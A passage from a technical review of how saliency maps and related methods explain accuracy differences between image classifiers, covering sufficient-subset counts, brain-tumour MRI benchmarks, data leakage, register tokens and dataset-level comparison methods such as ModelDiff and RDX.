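where $t$ is the network's average confidence on the original photographs and $b$ its average on fully blurred ones. If $t$ is 0.70, $b$ is 0.05 and $s$ is 0.50, the score is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69.

Jiang and colleagues made the maps with iGOS++, which searches for a mask that strongly affects the network's output. With their own maps, VGG19 and ConvNeXt-T scored 0.94 and 0.95. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with VGG19's maps, but VGG19 scored only 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's. Similarly, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with ResNet50's maps, but ResNet50 scored 0.72 with ConvNeXt-T's. They concluded that older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those that newer networks use.

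The asymmetry could also arise because VGG19 copes less well with partly blurred photographs. ConvNeXt-T's map might reveal features that VGG19 normally uses but can't recognise when their surroundings are blurred. Fine-tuning VGG19 on partly blurred photographs and repeating the test would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

Seed variation also accounts for some of the disagreement between networks. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Swin-T from different random seeds and tested each copy with the others' maps. The average score was 0.87 (standard deviation 0.05), compared with 0.94 for a network on its own map. Swin-T scored 0.82 with VGG19's maps, within one standard deviation of the average between copies. Its score of 0.75 with ConvNeXt-T's maps is clearer evidence that the two networks use different features.

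The quality of the maps also matters. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with Score-CAM, a version of CAM that weights each feature map by its measured effect on the output. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.63 with its own maps and 0.75 with VGG19's. ConvNeXt-T is unlikely to rely more on VGG19's features than on its own, so Score-CAM probably works less well on ConvNeXt-T. Nishankar and colleagues found more generally that the best explanation methods for convolutional networks are not reliably the best for transformers.

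Two other studies show that the result depends strongly on the method. In one, Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME ranked highest for one network and measured how often another network's answer changed. When the second network was a vision transformer, ResNet-50's rankings were no more effective than random ones, while those of a transformer trained from another seed were clearly better. However, LIME relies on masking, which ResNet-50 handles badly, so the rankings may not have described ResNet-50 itself. The result therefore doesn't establish that the two architectures use different features.

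Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, gave convolutional networks only the regions selected by another network's saliency map. On whole images, EfficientNet-B6 was 75.9% accurate. With a method that searches for a sufficient mask, it scored 73.6% on regions selected by a similar convolutional network and 71.9% on regions selected by a transformer. With Grad-CAM, the scores were 55.7% and 44.2%. Using a transformer's regions instead of a similar convolutional network's therefore appeared to lower accuracy by 1.7 points with the mask search and 11.5 points with Grad-CAM.

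Jiang and colleagues also averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and ResNet50-C2, which were 82.1%, 81.2% and 80.0% accurate. The combination reached 82.9%, so the networks make partly different errors. But averaging several separately trained networks of one architecture often improves accuracy too. Averaging three ConvNeXt-T networks for comparison would show whether the different architectures add anything.

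### Do the counts only measure tolerance of blurred patches?

This method takes all its counts from photographs with most of their content hidden. A network with many sub-explanations may combine evidence from many regions when it classifies a whole photograph, or it may just tolerate blurred patches well.

The filling has a large effect on the counts. When Jiang and colleagues used plain grey instead of blur, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. The order stayed the same, but Swin-T's count went from about 24 times ResNet50's to about 6 times, so the size of the difference depends partly on how the test is done.

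Training can also change how well a network tolerates hidden regions. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) replaced patches of test photographs with patches from other photographs. ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin, although Jiang and colleagues had found high counts for both networks with blurred patches. A network that tolerates one kind of occlusion evidently won't always tolerate another.

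Lee and colleagues then added similar mixtures to the training data. If 30% of a dog photograph's patches came from a photograph of a car, the label became 70% dog and 30% car, before some further smoothing. ConvNeXt trained this way tolerated foreign patches about as well as the original Swin, while the same training hardly changed Swin's tolerance. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs stayed at 82.1%. On photographs of objects partly hidden behind blocks or cardboard, ConvNeXt-T's top five answers included the right class 42.6% of the time, up from 40.4%. The new training also left out random erasing, another technique that hides parts of training images, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of mixing.

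Jain and colleagues obtained a similar result by retraining ResNet-50 on photographs with half of their patches removed at random. After retraining, its predictions changed much less often when patches were removed, whereas retraining a vision transformer in the same way made little difference. In both studies, a difference that seemed to come from the architecture depended partly on the training data.

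Augmentation is unlikely to explain all of Jiang and colleagues' results. The three ResNet50 networks with modern augmentation had between 332 and 592 sub-explanations, at most twice as many as the original and far fewer than Swin-T. Augmentation is even less likely to explain the normalisation result, because that experiment compared versions of the same network. But ordinary test photographs contain no artificially blurred patches, which helps explain how a network's tolerance of them can change so much while its accuracy hardly changes.

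The counts also depend on how sharply a network's probabilities respond to its class scores. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one scores 2 higher than the other on the full image but 0.5 lower when a patch is missing. The correct class then has a probability of 0.88 on the full image and 0.38 on the partial one, a ratio of 0.43, so the partial image falls below the 50% threshold. Halving every class score changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.44, a ratio of 0.60, and the partial image now counts as a sub-explanation. The network's accuracy is the same, and it still misclassifies the partial image, because halving the scores doesn't change which class scores highest.

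The scale of the networks' probabilities may affect the normalisation experiment. In the cross-tests, the ConvNeXt and Swin versions with batch normalisation scored 1.24 and 1.11 on their own maps. Scores above 1 mean that these networks were on average more confident in partly revealed photographs than in whole ones, which is unusual. Counting the sets that preserve the predicted class, instead of those that preserve a share of its probability, would remove the effect of scale.

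### Counts that preserve the predicted class

Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) used that criterion in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* Their algorithm repeatedly removes the least important region of a photograph, stopping before the predicted class changes. It sets aside what remains as one "view" and searches the rest of the photograph for another. Because the views can't overlap, their number measures something like Jiang and colleagues' disjunctive behaviour. Across convolutional networks and transformers, the average number of views had a rank correlation of 0.93 with ImageNet accuracy.

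The link is much weaker in Jiang and colleagues' data. Across their 13 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and the number of minimal sufficient explanations is about 0.56, and it falls to about 0.28 without the two oldest networks, VGG19 and ResNet50. Jiang and colleagues' explanations can overlap and use a different threshold from Kawano and colleagues', so the two counts aren't equivalent. Kawano and colleagues' networks also covered a much wider range of accuracy, going back to AlexNet.

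Kawano and colleagues found the same pattern within one network. ResNet-101 was right on 53.8% of photographs with one view, 80.8% of those with two and 93.7% of those with ten or more. The photographs with one view may be harder to classify. For example, those that the network labelled "pizza" from one view included pizzas without tomato sauce or toppings and some photographs that didn't show pizza. Kawano and colleagues didn't train a network to use more views and measure its accuracy, so the number of views could be a result of good features rather than the cause of higher accuracy.

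In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) criticised the 90% threshold directly. If a network is only 40% confident in its answer, a set of patches can pass with 36% even though another class now has a higher probability. They also objected to fixed patches, which can include many unnecessary pixels. Their own method searches for a nearly minimal set of pixels that preserves the top answer when a constant value replaces the rest. They applied it to 15 networks and 1,000 photographs, half of which had labels for measuring accuracy. These are five of the networks:

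| | Share of the image needed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant (transformer) | 5.4 | 89.4 |
| ViT Large (transformer) | 9.9 | 90.0 |
| ViT Huge V1 (transformer) | 15.6 | 88.2 |
| ResNet152-D (convolutional) | 13.4 | 82.8 |
| Inception V3 (convolutional) | 23.9 | 80.0 |

The more accurate networks often needed less of the image, but there were clear exceptions, such as ViT Huge V1, which needed slightly more than ResNet152-D and was 5.4 points more accurate. The larger networks had also trained on more data, which could have raised their accuracy and separately made them better at recognising fragments. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, and that networks with large sets may be worse at handling mostly blank images. In either case, the size of the set would not measure how well a network ignores irrelevant regions.

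The networks also relied on different pixels when they agreed on the right answer. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas), which ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between the best networks of the five architectures. Despite the low overlap, one network might still be able to use the other's pixels, because a photograph can contain several sufficient sets and the comparison used only the highest-ranked one. Cross-testing is a better way to check this.

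In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) searched for sufficient regions by gradually adjusting a mask instead of adding or deleting patches. They replaced the hidden pixels with a mixture of blur and a distorted copy of the photograph, and penalised both the size of the mask and any change in the network's output. The search often selected different regions for a transformer and a ConvNeXt, and these preserved each network's output about equally well. Within a single network, the region also depended on whether the mask had to preserve a class probability or the network's internal description of the image. A difference between two networks' masks therefore needs a cross-test before it can count as a difference in the information the networks can use.

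## Six architectures on brain tumour scans

The dark background around the head in a brain scan should be uninformative, so brain scans offer a simple test of whether more accurate networks ignore such regions. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six networks to classify magnetic resonance images as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny are convolutional networks. Swin-V2-S is a transformer whose patches exchange information mostly within small windows. ViT-L/16, DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP-448 are plain vision transformers, in which every patch can draw on the whole image at every layer. ViT-L/16 was pretrained on labelled photographs, DINOv2-L on unlabelled ones and MedSigLIP-448 on medical images with text.

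On 1,600 test images from the same public collection as the training images, accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%. None of the 15 differences between pairs of networks was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 1,675 scans from another dataset, BDNeuro-MRI, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, and 12 of the 15 differences were significant. So there was a large accuracy gap to explain only on the BDNeuro-MRI scans.

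### Border brightness, masking and external accuracy

For 40 scans with tumours, Asare measured what share of each Grad-CAM map's total fell in the outer 10% of the image. In a separate masking test on all 1,600 images, Asare blacked out everything outside an approximate outline of the brain, then blacked out the brain and left only the background. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| | Map total at the border (%) | Accuracy lost without the background (points) | Accuracy from the background alone (%) | External accuracy (%) |
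|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.5 | 1.1 | 25.8 | 93.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 3.9 | 0.9 | 27.7 | 93.1 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.8 | 1.3 | 39.9 | 86.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 32.9 | 0.6 | 27.4 | 95.0 |
| DINOv2-L | 41.5 | 0.4 | 32.4 | 92.7 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 35.2 | 1.3 | 25.9 | 77.6 |

Removing the background lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points for the three plain transformers and 1.1 points for the other three, although the maps suggest that the plain transformers rely heavily on the background and the others ignore it. These losses are small, between 6 and 21 images out of 1,600. The test also changes the images less than most masking tests do, because the background of a brain scan is usually dark already.

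Border brightness didn't predict external accuracy either. ViT-L/16 was the most accurate network on the external scans, though a third of the total brightness in its saliency maps was at the border. Swin-V2-S had under 1% there, yet its accuracy fell by 8.5 points on the external scans. It was also the best of the six at classifying scans from the background alone.

The border percentages are hard to interpret because Asare doesn't define "outer 10%", so we don't know what percentage a uniform map would have there. If it means a strip one tenth of the image's width along each side, the border covers $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, of the image, and a uniform map would have 36% of its total there. The values for the plain transformers are close to that, so their maps might be diffuse rather than concentrated at the border.

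Asare also made occlusion maps of the same 40 scans, and the ranking of the networks changed. Of the six networks, DINOv2-L had the smallest share of its map total on the tumour with Grad-CAM (1.3%, less than the 2.1% expected by chance) and the largest with occlusion (8.5%). The occlusion result comes from changing the scan itself, so it is probably better evidence of what DINOv2-L uses.

### Why MedSigLIP-448 failed on the external scans

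Asare suggests that MedSigLIP-448 may have learned more about which dataset a scan came from, which would make it more accurate on familiar sources and less accurate on new ones. The evidence is its bright borders and the fact that a simple classifier could identify a scan's source dataset from its internal features 86.4% of the time, more often than for any other network. Asare calls the explanation consistent with these signals "but not proven by them".

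The border evidence is weak because ViT-L/16 and DINOv2-L had similar borders and lost only 0.3 and 2.0 points on the external scans. The source evidence fits the extremes, since the source was hardest to identify from ViT-L/16's features (82.3%). It doesn't fit Swin-V2-S. The source was harder to identify from its features than from ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny's (83.7% against 84.8%), but its accuracy fell much further. A network can also encode the source without using it to classify.

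The published rates imply that most of the external errors were tumours classified as "no tumour", about 324 of 375 for MedSigLIP-448 and 192 of 234 for Swin-V2-S. But MedSigLIP-448 still ranked the scans well, and its average area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.985 to 0.981. This area is the probability that a scan of a given class scores higher for that class than a scan of another class does.

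A "no tumour" score that was too high on nearly every external scan could produce this combination. Subtracting a constant from the score would then recover much of the lost accuracy. Grad-CAM couldn't reveal this error, because adding a constant to a class score doesn't change its gradient. To test the idea, one could fit a constant for each class on part of the external scans and measure accuracy on the rest.

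### What the brain mask leaves untested

The mask separates the brain from the background but doesn't separate the tumour from healthy tissue. A network that stays accurate when the background is removed can still rely on healthy anatomy, the angle of the slice or the contrast of the scan.

The background is informative in this collection. Asare trained simple classifiers on only the background of each image, using features from three of the pretrained networks before those networks were trained on brain scans. The classifiers reached 84% to 89% accuracy, though some of the information may come from the outline of the blackened brain. The fully trained networks did much worse on the background alone, so they apparently made little use of the information there.

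Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, masked the tumours in the Figshare dataset, which has 3,064 scans of three tumour types from 233 patients, with an expert outline of each tumour. With the tumour hidden, 44 trained networks had balanced accuracies (the average accuracy over the classes) of about 80% to 93%. With only the tumour visible, they scored 36% to 48%, where guessing would give 33%.

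The low scores are weak evidence, because a tumour on an empty canvas looks nothing like a training image. The high scores are stronger evidence, since unfamiliar images usually lower accuracy. The hole left by the tumour could still reveal its size and position, which help to identify a pituitary tumour, for instance. Even so, these networks could often classify the tumour type correctly when the image contained no tumour tissue. A test that removes only the background could not have detected this.

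### Why transformer maps can be bright on empty patches

Grad-CAM was designed for the feature maps of convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead represents each image patch as a list of numbers, called a token, and usually adds a class token that collects information for the answer. Attention mixes information between the tokens at each layer, so bright cells in a vision transformer's Grad-CAM map can be misleading for the same reason as in EfficientViT's.

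Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or similar methods to vision transformers, and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted the method. They list six places within each layer where the map's values could come from, and the choice changes what the map measures.

Asare documents how the maps were made, and the choices differ between networks. ViT-L/16's classifier uses only the class token, which leaves the patch tokens in the last layer with no gradient, so Asare used the layer before it. For DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP-448, Asare took the maps from the final tokens. The grids had 14 × 14 cells for ViT-L/16, 16 × 16 for DINOv2-L and 32 × 32 for MedSigLIP-448.

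Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large DINOv2 network had a norm, or overall size, roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. The researchers proposed that the network reuses these redundant tokens to store information about the whole image.

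Two experiments support this. A simple classifier identified a patch's position from its token 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for high-norm ones. When a classifier had to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single token, it was 79.1% accurate with high-norm tokens and 17.1% with ordinary ones. So a high-norm token from an empty patch of sky can contain a lot of information about the aircraft and little about the sky.

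If such tokens make up 2% of the patches and have values ten times as large as the rest, they account for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.98), or 17%, of the map's total. A viewer would see bright spots on the background and might infer that the network relies on a shortcut there, even though the information came from the object.

High-norm tokens may explain the bright borders on the brain scans, but Asare didn't measure token norms. The maps for DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP-448 were also computed after a normalisation step that evens out those norms. That step would prevent a few huge values from dominating the map, but it wouldn't restore the local information that the high-norm tokens had lost.

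The evidence on DINOv2-L, one of Asare's networks, is mixed. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in DINOv2 networks of that size and larger. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found patches in DINOv2-L that received unusually strong attention without unusually large norms. They also found high-norm tokens in some smaller networks. In Swin transformers, these tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the image rather than on isolated background patches. The same saliency method could therefore highlight the background for a plain transformer and the object for a Swin transformer, even if both used the object.

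Darcet and colleagues removed the high-norm tokens by adding a few tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Networks trained with registers had much cleaner attention maps, but their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. It stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III, went from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP and rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2.

One could check this directly by training DINOv2-L with and without registers on the same brain scans and seeing whether the border brightness in the maps disappears while accuracy stays the same. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) offers a way to make the comparison without retraining, by editing the activations that create high-norm tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) switches off features inside register tokens to study what they do.

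### Better localisation without clearly better faithfulness

Asare's maps changed when the weights were randomised, as the test required, but they located tumours poorly. The pointing game measures how often a map's brightest point lies on the tumour. On 165 scans with expert outlines, the best result was 25.5%, from ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny with Grad-CAM. The outlined scans all came from Figshare, and the six networks classified 98% to nearly 100% of that dataset's test scans correctly. Either the networks used much more than the tumour or the maps failed to show what they used, and localisation alone can't establish which.

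Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested what happens when training improves localisation. They trained a ResNet-50 on the Figshare scans in the usual way, then trained another with an extra objective that rewards consistent maps. If the scan is flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map should flip or crop in the same way. For scan $x_i$ with map $g(x_i)$ and random transformation $T_i$, the extra loss is

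$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\; g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\; g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau}}.$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two maps, $\tau$ is 0.5, and the sum runs over all scans in a training batch. In a batch of two scans, if the transformed map has a similarity of 0.9 to the map of its own transformed scan and 0.3 to that of the other scan, the loss is 0.26. If the first similarity drops to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.51. Training never uses the tumour outlines.

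The table gives averages over five test groups, with each patient's scans kept in a single group:

| | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.2 | 36.0 |
| Map total on the tumour (%) | 11.2 | 18.0 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

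Localisation clearly improved, but the three faithfulness measures gave mixed results. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and the third measure, which removes the highest-ranked regions one after another, didn't change. Akter and colleagues conclude that a map can match the tumour's location more closely without describing what the network uses any better.

These results don't show that concentrating on the tumour made the second network more accurate. Its gain of 1.2 points is smaller than the standard deviation between test groups (1.9 points for ordinary training and 1.6 with the extra objective), and the study used only one random seed. Akter and colleagues don't treat the gain as evidence of better classification. On pituitary tumours, the pointing-game score rose from 7.1% to 12.7% while accuracy fell from 94.9% to 94.3%.

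The pituitary results also show how one faithfulness measure can mislead. With ordinary training, the deletion area was only 0.07, which by itself suggests an excellent map, because the probability fell sharply soon after the highest-ranked pixels were removed. But the insertion area was also low, at 0.43. A network that assigns a high probability to "pituitary" only when most of the scan is visible would have low values on both measures, however good or bad its map was.

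One could test whether the second network relies more on tumours by replacing each tumour with realistic healthy tissue and comparing how much the two networks' probabilities fall. If the extra objective increased that reliance, the second network's probabilities should fall further.

### How data leakage creates or hides accuracy gaps

Data leakage means the test data share images, patients or other information with the training data, so a network can score well without being able to classify new scans. Leakage can change the accuracy gap between two networks for reasons unrelated to which parts of a scan they use.

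Asare's collection combines three older datasets, and 35.6% of its test images have a near-identical copy in the training folder. Of the 305 test images that Asare traced to Figshare, 296 came from patients who also had scans in the training folder.

Leakage creates an accuracy gap if it helps one network more than another. Li and Oluwadare trained four convolutional networks twice, first with all of each patient's scans in either the training set or the test set, then with the scans spread over both. Spreading them raised balanced accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points. ResNet50 gained 4.3 points and DenseNet121 gained 3.2, so a DenseNet121 lead of 0.7 points became a ResNet50 lead of 0.4. The reversal did not recur in three new splits of the data or with two new training seeds. Anyone using saliency maps to explain ResNet50's lead would therefore have been explaining seed variation.

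Leakage shrinks the accuracy gap between networks when it fills the test set with images that every network gets right. BDNeuro-MRI had 5,941 scans, and Asare removed 4,266 because they were nearly identical to images in the original collection. On the remaining 1,675 scans, ViT-L/16 beat MedSigLIP-448 by 17.4 points. If Asare had kept the duplicates and both networks had classified all of them correctly, the gap would have been 17.4 × 1,675/5,941, or 4.9 points.

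But duplicates don't explain why the six networks looked equally good on the internal test. Asare removed the test images that had copies in the training folder or came from patients known to be in it. Accuracy fell to between 90.3% and 91.7%, and MedSigLIP-448 was still only 0.5 points behind ViT-L/16. The large gap appeared only with scans from a different dataset.

Memorised images may explain only part of the fall of about four points. The networks were almost perfect on the Figshare images, so removing 296 of them makes the remaining test set harder. For EfficientNetV2-M, this accounts for about one point of the fall. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, tested nine architectures on another release of the same collection. They removed the 28.8% of test images that had near-identical copies in the training set, and balanced accuracy rose by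 0.9 points on average.

A scan's source also leaks information about its label, because almost all the "no tumour" scans come from one of the older datasets. A network can therefore do well by recognising that dataset. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished scans with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 96.7% for ResNet-50 and 98.9% for the best network. The networks don't receive these properties as input, but resizing and compression can leave traces in the pixels. A heatmap may not reveal such traces, as with the detectors of AI-generated photographs.

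Changing the source of the test scans can also reverse a ranking. In Vangala and colleagues' study, ResNet-50 beat ResNet-18 by 1.2 points on the official test set. On scans from another collection, after they removed images that also appeared in the training collection, ResNet-18 won by 9.4 points, although some of the labels on the scans from the other collection are wrong.

The maps did not reveal which test images had copies in the training set. Vangala and colleagues found that 29.1% of the map total lay outside the brain for these images and 28.1% for the others. They interpret this similarity as evidence against memorisation, but a network could recognise a memorised scan from the brain itself, and its map would then look normal.

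In *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumor Classification*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) found that ShuffleNetV2 (98.4%) and EfficientNet-B0 (98.2%) were statistically tied when similar images were kept together during testing. On a dataset excluded from training, ShuffleNetV2 scored 66.2% and EfficientNet-B0 scored 78.4%. They read Grad-CAM examples for ShuffleNetV2 as showing that it relies on tumours, and concluded that using the right regions doesn't guarantee good results on new data. But the maps don't establish that ShuffleNetV2 used the right regions, and they can't explain the 12-point gap without maps of EfficientNet-B0 for comparison. Pretraining is a plausible explanation, because EfficientNet-B0 started from ImageNet weights and ShuffleNetV2 from random ones.

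Training details can affect accuracy as much as architecture does. When Asare trained a high-resolution ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny with MedSigLIP-448's batch size and pixel scaling, its accuracy dropped from 95.9% to 94.2%. That 1.7-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six networks on the internal test.

Asare also trained each network only once, and results may vary much more between seeds on external data than on the official test. For Swin-T, a relative of Swin-V2-S, Vangala and colleagues found a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.4 points on the official test and 7.2 points on the external scans. Swin-V2-S's fall of 8.5 points could therefore be partly due to chance in its single training run. Asare's significance tests account for chance in which scans the test set contains, but not for variation between training runs.

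## Finding a difference between two classifiers and then testing it

In most of the cases so far, researchers compared heatmaps by eye and then proposed a reason for the accuracy gap. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for differences without heatmaps, by comparing how training examples influence the networks' predictions under two training procedures. They then altered images to check what they had found.

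### Comparing networks by their training data

ModelDiff uses datamodels, which predict how a network would classify one test image $x$ if it had trained on only part of the training set. To fit a datamodel, researchers train many networks on random subsets and record each one's output for $x$, such as the lead of the correct class's score over the others. A linear regression then gives every training image $i$ a weight $\theta_i$, so that the output after training on a subset $S'$ is roughly

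$$f(x, S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i.$$

If three training images have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, a network trained on the first and third should have a lead of about 0.4. On CIFAR-10, *Datamodels* (2022) found that such predictions agreed almost perfectly with the average output of networks trained on new subsets.

The weights refer to training images rather than pixels or grid cells, so they can be compared across architectures as long as the training set is the same. They also describe the average result of a training procedure, which reduces the influence of seed variation but requires researchers to train many networks for each procedure.

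Most of what influences one procedure also influences the other. To remove this shared part, Shah and colleagues scale each datamodel to length 1 and subtract its projection onto the other:

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \big(\theta^{(1)} \cdot \theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}.$$

Suppose the training set has two photographs, one of a spider on a wall and one of a spider on a web. For some test image, the weights on these photographs are (0.6, 0.8) under procedure 1 and (1, 0) under procedure 2. Removing the shared part, (0.6, 0), from procedure 1's weights leaves (0, 0.8), so only procedure 1 relies on the web photograph for this image.

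Principal component analysis then finds the directions, or combinations of training images, along which these remainders vary most across the test set. Shah and colleagues check that each direction matters much more to one procedure than to the other, and pick out the test images that fit it best. A person then looks for a feature those images share.

### Spider webs and data augmentation

In one case study, Shah and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on Living17, a set of ImageNet photographs of 17 kinds of animal. Networks trained with random cropping and mirroring averaged 89% accuracy, and those trained without them averaged 81%. One direction corresponded to images of spiders on webs, which suggested that the networks trained with cropping and mirroring relied more on the webs than the others did.

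To test this, the researchers laid a web pattern at 30% opacity over whole photographs. The average probability of "spider" rose by 11 percentage points in the networks trained with cropping and mirroring and by 1 point in the others. Another direction picked out salamanders with yellow spots, and adding yellow dots raised the probability of "salamander" by 14 points in the first group and 2 points in the second. A photograph covered by a web is unfamiliar to both kinds of network, but general confusion wouldn't explain why the probability rose for the class the researchers had predicted.

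So the more accurate networks relied more on the web, which isn't part of the spider. This is the opposite of filtering out the background, and it may have helped on test photographs in which spiders sit on webs. However, the experiment measured confidence, not accuracy. If the 17 classes are equally common, getting every spider right instead of none would add only 5.9 points to overall accuracy, so the webs can't account for the whole 8-point gap.

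Another case study compared networks pretrained on ImageNet, which were 89.1% accurate at separating land birds from water birds, with networks trained from scratch, which were 63.9% accurate. Adding a yellow patch raised the probability of "landbird" by 12 points in the networks trained from scratch but lowered it in the pretrained ones. Adding a human face to the background raised that probability by up to 4 points in the pretrained networks and had no significant effect on the others. Pretraining apparently weakened one shortcut and introduced another, but the experiment didn't measure how much either contributed to the 25-point gap in accuracy.

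ModelDiff also found similar directions when Shah and colleagues used only images on which the two procedures led to the same predictions. Both procedures are equally accurate on those images, so the differences ModelDiff found do not contribute to an accuracy gap there.

### Newer methods for comparing vision networks

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced RSVC, a method for comparing the concepts inside two networks. It breaks one network's activations into a few recurring patterns and predicts the strength of each pattern from the other network's activations. If the prediction fails, the first network may represent a concept that the second does not.

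The first test of RSVC used two networks with a planted difference. One network trained on bird photographs in which a small pink square appeared on 70% of the common eiders, a kind of duck. For the other, the square appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it was useless as a cue. RSVC found the pink-square concept in the first network and measured a similarity of almost zero for it in the second. Both networks were about 34% accurate despite this clear difference in what they had learned.

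RSVC includes a replacement test, which replaces the strength of one concept in a network with the value predicted from the other network, then checks whether the first network's answers change. Replacing important concepts that the other network represented poorly tended to change more answers. This result confirms that the internal pattern matters, but not that its description is right. For example, one ResNet-50 concept seemed to represent hands lifting barbells, and a vision transformer lacked it. Kondapaneni and colleagues based that description on image patches, which a language model described similarly. Editing the hands out of the photographs would test the description.

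The same researchers introduced RDX in *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025). RDX looks for groups of images that one network treats as similar and the other doesn't. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance in each network. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the ranks of a second image in networks A and B, the difference is

$$G = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{D_A - D_B}{\min(D_A, D_B)}\right),$$

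where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the value levels off. Ranks of 1 and 101 give a fraction of −100, while ranks of 500 and 600 give only −0.2, so RDX concentrates on images that at least one network considers close.

Kondapaneni and colleagues used RDX to investigate why a small network's accuracy on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s rose from 94% after one round of training to 98% after five. A standard concept method produced nearly identical pictures for both versions. With RDX, they found particular styles of the three digits that the earlier version mixed together. A simple next step would be to count how many of the earlier version's extra errors fall in those groups.

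RDX also found deliberately introduced differences, such as the removal of "spotted wing" from a list of concepts used to classify birds. That validates the method, but Kondapaneni and colleagues didn't test its descriptions of unknown differences by altering images. They acknowledge that linking such differences to performance needs more work. In a comparison on maple trees, only some of RDX's explanations matched differences in classification.

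Other methods vary in how much they test:

- *DiG-IN* (2023) generates images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible, including a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt. Each image is a direct test of both networks, but the reason for the disagreement is still open to interpretation.
- *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes what a network relies on, then edits or generates images to test the idea. It studies one network at a time, but researchers could run the same edits through two.
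- *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the features that a compressed and an uncompressed network share from those exclusive to one. It also replaces internal activations to find which components affect the answer, which is a different question from whether an exclusive feature does.
- *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) uses one network's representation to predict where several networks will disagree. It locates the differences without explaining them.

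*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has nearly the opposite aim of finding concepts that several networks share. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that methods of this kind can wrongly report a feature as exclusive to one network when the other represents it differently, and recommends treating such features as hypotheses.

### Measuring the share of an accuracy gap

Once researchers have a proposed cause, they can remove it and measure the accuracy gap again. If $G$ is the gap before the intervention and $G'$ the gap after it, the share explained is

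$$\frac{G - G'}{G}.$$

On the Meat spectra, ResNet scored 97% and FCN 83%. The proposed cause was an irrelevant bump in the spectra that influenced FCN's predictions. Suppose masking the bump raised FCN to 90% and left ResNet at 97%. The gap would shrink from 14 points to 7, so the bump would explain half of it. This masking result is invented, as are the other outcomes for Meat below.

The share alone can mislead, so researchers should report both accuracies with it. For example, if masking left FCN at 83% and lowered ResNet to 90%, the share would also be half, but ResNet would be ahead partly because it used the bump, which contradicts the original explanation.

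The share can also be negative. When Xiao and colleagues replaced matching backgrounds with random ones, ResNet-50's lead over MobileNetV3 grew from 12.6 to 20.2 points, a share of −60%. An intervention can greatly change how a network behaves while removing little of its lead. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation in Swin-T removed almost 80% of its sub-explanations, but only about a tenth of its lead over ResNet-50.

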